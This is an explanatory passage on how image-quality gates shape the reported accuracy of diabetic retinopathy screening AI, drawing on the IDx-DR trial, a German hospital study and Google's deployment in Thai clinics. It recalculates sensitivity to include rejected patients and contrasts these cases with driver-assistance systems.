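Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors can prevent much of the resulting blindness if they find the damage early. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, looks for this damage in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor's review. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026).

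The authorisation relied partly on a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The company that makes IDx-DR funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it and to the results until the trial ended. The claim's operating conditions are set by who took part, since the participants had no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease and the trial excluded people with lasting vision loss or blurred vision.

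The input condition was that the photographs passed IDx-DR's own quality algorithm, which checks focus, colour balance, exposure and the area of the retina shown. Existing clinic staff, who had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training, took two photographs of each eye. If the software rejected the images, they could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more. About 65% of participants needed only one attempt, and 23.6% needed the drops.

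Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and three experienced readers graded them without knowing the software's answers. The software was meant to detect retinopathy that was more than mild, swelling at the centre of the retina, or both. It detected 87.2% of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The software accepted the images of 96.1% of the patients who had a reference grading.

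The estimated sensitivity exceeded a target of 85%, as Abràmoff and colleagues report, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. A buyer who wants a limit with stated confidence can therefore rely on a sensitivity of about 81%, the lower bound at 97.5% confidence. At that sensitivity, the system would miss nearly one case in five.

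### Counting the rejected patients

The trial's sensitivity and specificity leave out 33 patients whose images the software rejected. Reference gradings exist for all of them, and ten had the disease, so the figures can be recalculated from the raw counts:

| Treatment of the 33 rejected patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Counted as failures | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
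| Counted as referrals to a specialist | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

The first row differs slightly from the published figures because those come from a statistical model. Specificity is the same in the other two rows because a healthy patient who has to see a specialist counts as a false alarm in both.

Which row is right depends on what happens to patients after a rejection. If s is the sensitivity among accepted patients, r is the share of people with the disease whom the gate rejects, and a is the share of those who then see a specialist, the sensitivity of the whole screening programme is

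(1 − r) × s + r × a

This assumes the specialist always finds the disease. In the trial, r was 10 of 208, or 4.8%. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. If half the rejected patients went to a specialist, the sensitivity would be 85.6%.

Another 40 participants had no complete reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues made the worst-case assumption that the software was wrong about all of them, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%, implying about 16 more missed cases. If the ten rejected patients with the disease were also counted as missed, sensitivity would be 173 of 224, or about 77%. The true sensitivity is very probably higher, but this shows how much the result depends on patients the main calculation leaves out.

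With few rejections, the choice between the rows changes the sensitivity by only about five percentage points, but the choice matters far more when the gate rejects many patients. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not obtain images from 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%, so only 63.4% got a result.

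If the trial's sensitivity of 87.4% applied to those patients, and the disease were equally common among the rest, the programme's sensitivity would lie between 55% and 92%, depending on how many of the rest saw a specialist. Similarly, in the German study, the software agreed with an eye doctor on the grade of disease in 54.2% of patients with a result, but in only 34.2% of all examined patients.

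The comparison with the trial is somewhat unfair to the product, because the German protocol did not allow eye drops or new photographs after a rejection. Hunfeld and colleagues wanted to imitate a busy clinic and avoid the small risk from widening the pupils. Their patients were also in hospital, and some already had severe eye disease. But the study shows how much the trial's 96.1% depended on repeated attempts and eye drops. Clinics that skip those steps get a very different share of usable images, even with the same software.

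Image quality also depended on the operator. One medical student's images were unusable for 46.9% of patients on the first day and for none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months, the share rose to 18.8%. A supplier who promises a certain share of usable images therefore has to specify the training of the people who take them.

Some groups of patients were less likely to get a result. Patients with a result averaged 46 years old, compared with 61 for those whose images were rejected and 64 for those without a full set. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres got a result. Cataracts, which cloud the lens, also made rejection more common. Staff could not get a full set of images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe disease in the left eye, more than three times the overall share. The figure was 32% for the right eye, though that difference was not statistically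 significant.

*Deep learning from “passive feeding” to “selective eating” of real-world data* (2020) found a similar pattern in images from two Chinese eye centres. At one, 24.6% of poor-quality images showed retinal deposits that called for a referral, compared with 7.2% of good ones. At the other, the shares were 25.2% and 18.1%. An eye may be hard to photograph because of the disease itself, or because of another condition that also becomes more common with age. Leaving out rejected images can therefore remove many of the people it is most important for screening to find.

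### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists when Google tested a screening system there. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system was expected to give a result within ten minutes, and its accuracy in the laboratory was more than 90%. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of nurses and interviews with them at 11 clinics. It found that clinics with few resources had difficulty producing images of the quality the model required.

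The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a quality threshold. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work.

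Nurses were frustrated too, particularly when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. Editing puts any guarantee at risk, because a brightened image may pass the gate and still lack the detail the model needs. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

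A rejection rate of this size would be hard to sustain nationwide. Thailand's goal was to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. If a fifth of them had to see a specialist because of poor images, specialists would have 540,000 extra visits a year, or 2,700 each. This is only a rough illustration, since the reported rate counts images rather than patients, and a second photograph would sometimes be good enough.

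Google's researchers responded by changing the fallback for rejected images. The study's lead researcher explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) that blur or dark areas can hide features the system needs for a definite answer, so a cautious system rejects such images. Under the new protocol, eye specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patient's medical records, and then referred only the patients who needed it. This spared patients unnecessary trips and missed work without letting the model judge images it was not built for. It also gave some work back to the specialists the system was supposed to relieve.

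The German study suggests that a specialist's review of rejected images would spare only a minority of patients a new photograph or an examination. The images that IDx-DR rejected but eye doctors could read made up 5.1% of all available images, and fewer than one in five of those rejected. The gate also accepted 2.8% of images that the doctors considered unreadable.

A later Thai trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that Google's system performed about as well as retina specialists. When the system reported disease, it was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the specialists who reviewed the images. It referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines referrals for disease, unusable images and poor eyesight. A health service planning its clinics would need a separate figure for each reason, because better cameras or lighting could reduce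 only the referrals for unusable images.

Even complete accuracy figures would not show whether patients keep their sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most evidence on AI screening still concerns diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong gate

In the Tesla crashes, the gate allegedly let poor input through or reacted too late, and people on the road bore the risk. In the Thai clinics, a strict gate protected patients from unreliable results, but many of them had to travel and miss a day's work. The difference comes partly from the time available, since a patient can usually wait a few days for a specialist, while a driver may have only seconds to take over.

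Both systems trade errors against rejections, but their suppliers also have different incentives. The maker of a screening test can raise its published accuracy by rejecting more of the difficult images, as long as the calculation leaves out the rejected patients, so a buyer should look hardest at the rejected inputs. A carmaker whose gate is too cautious has a reason to loosen it, because drivers complain about needless warnings and braking. A buyer of the car should therefore look hardest at the poor inputs that the gate accepts.

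IDx-DR is much easier to judge because its trial fixed the software, population, definition of an error and number of attempts in advance, and the published counts are enough for others to recalculate the results. A comparable claim for a car might be that, when visibility falls below 100 metres, the system alerts the driver within one second in at least 99% of cases. As with the sign classifier, 299 independent and representative cases without a failure would support this with 95% confidence. Testers would have to measure visibility with an instrument that doesn't depend on the car's cameras.
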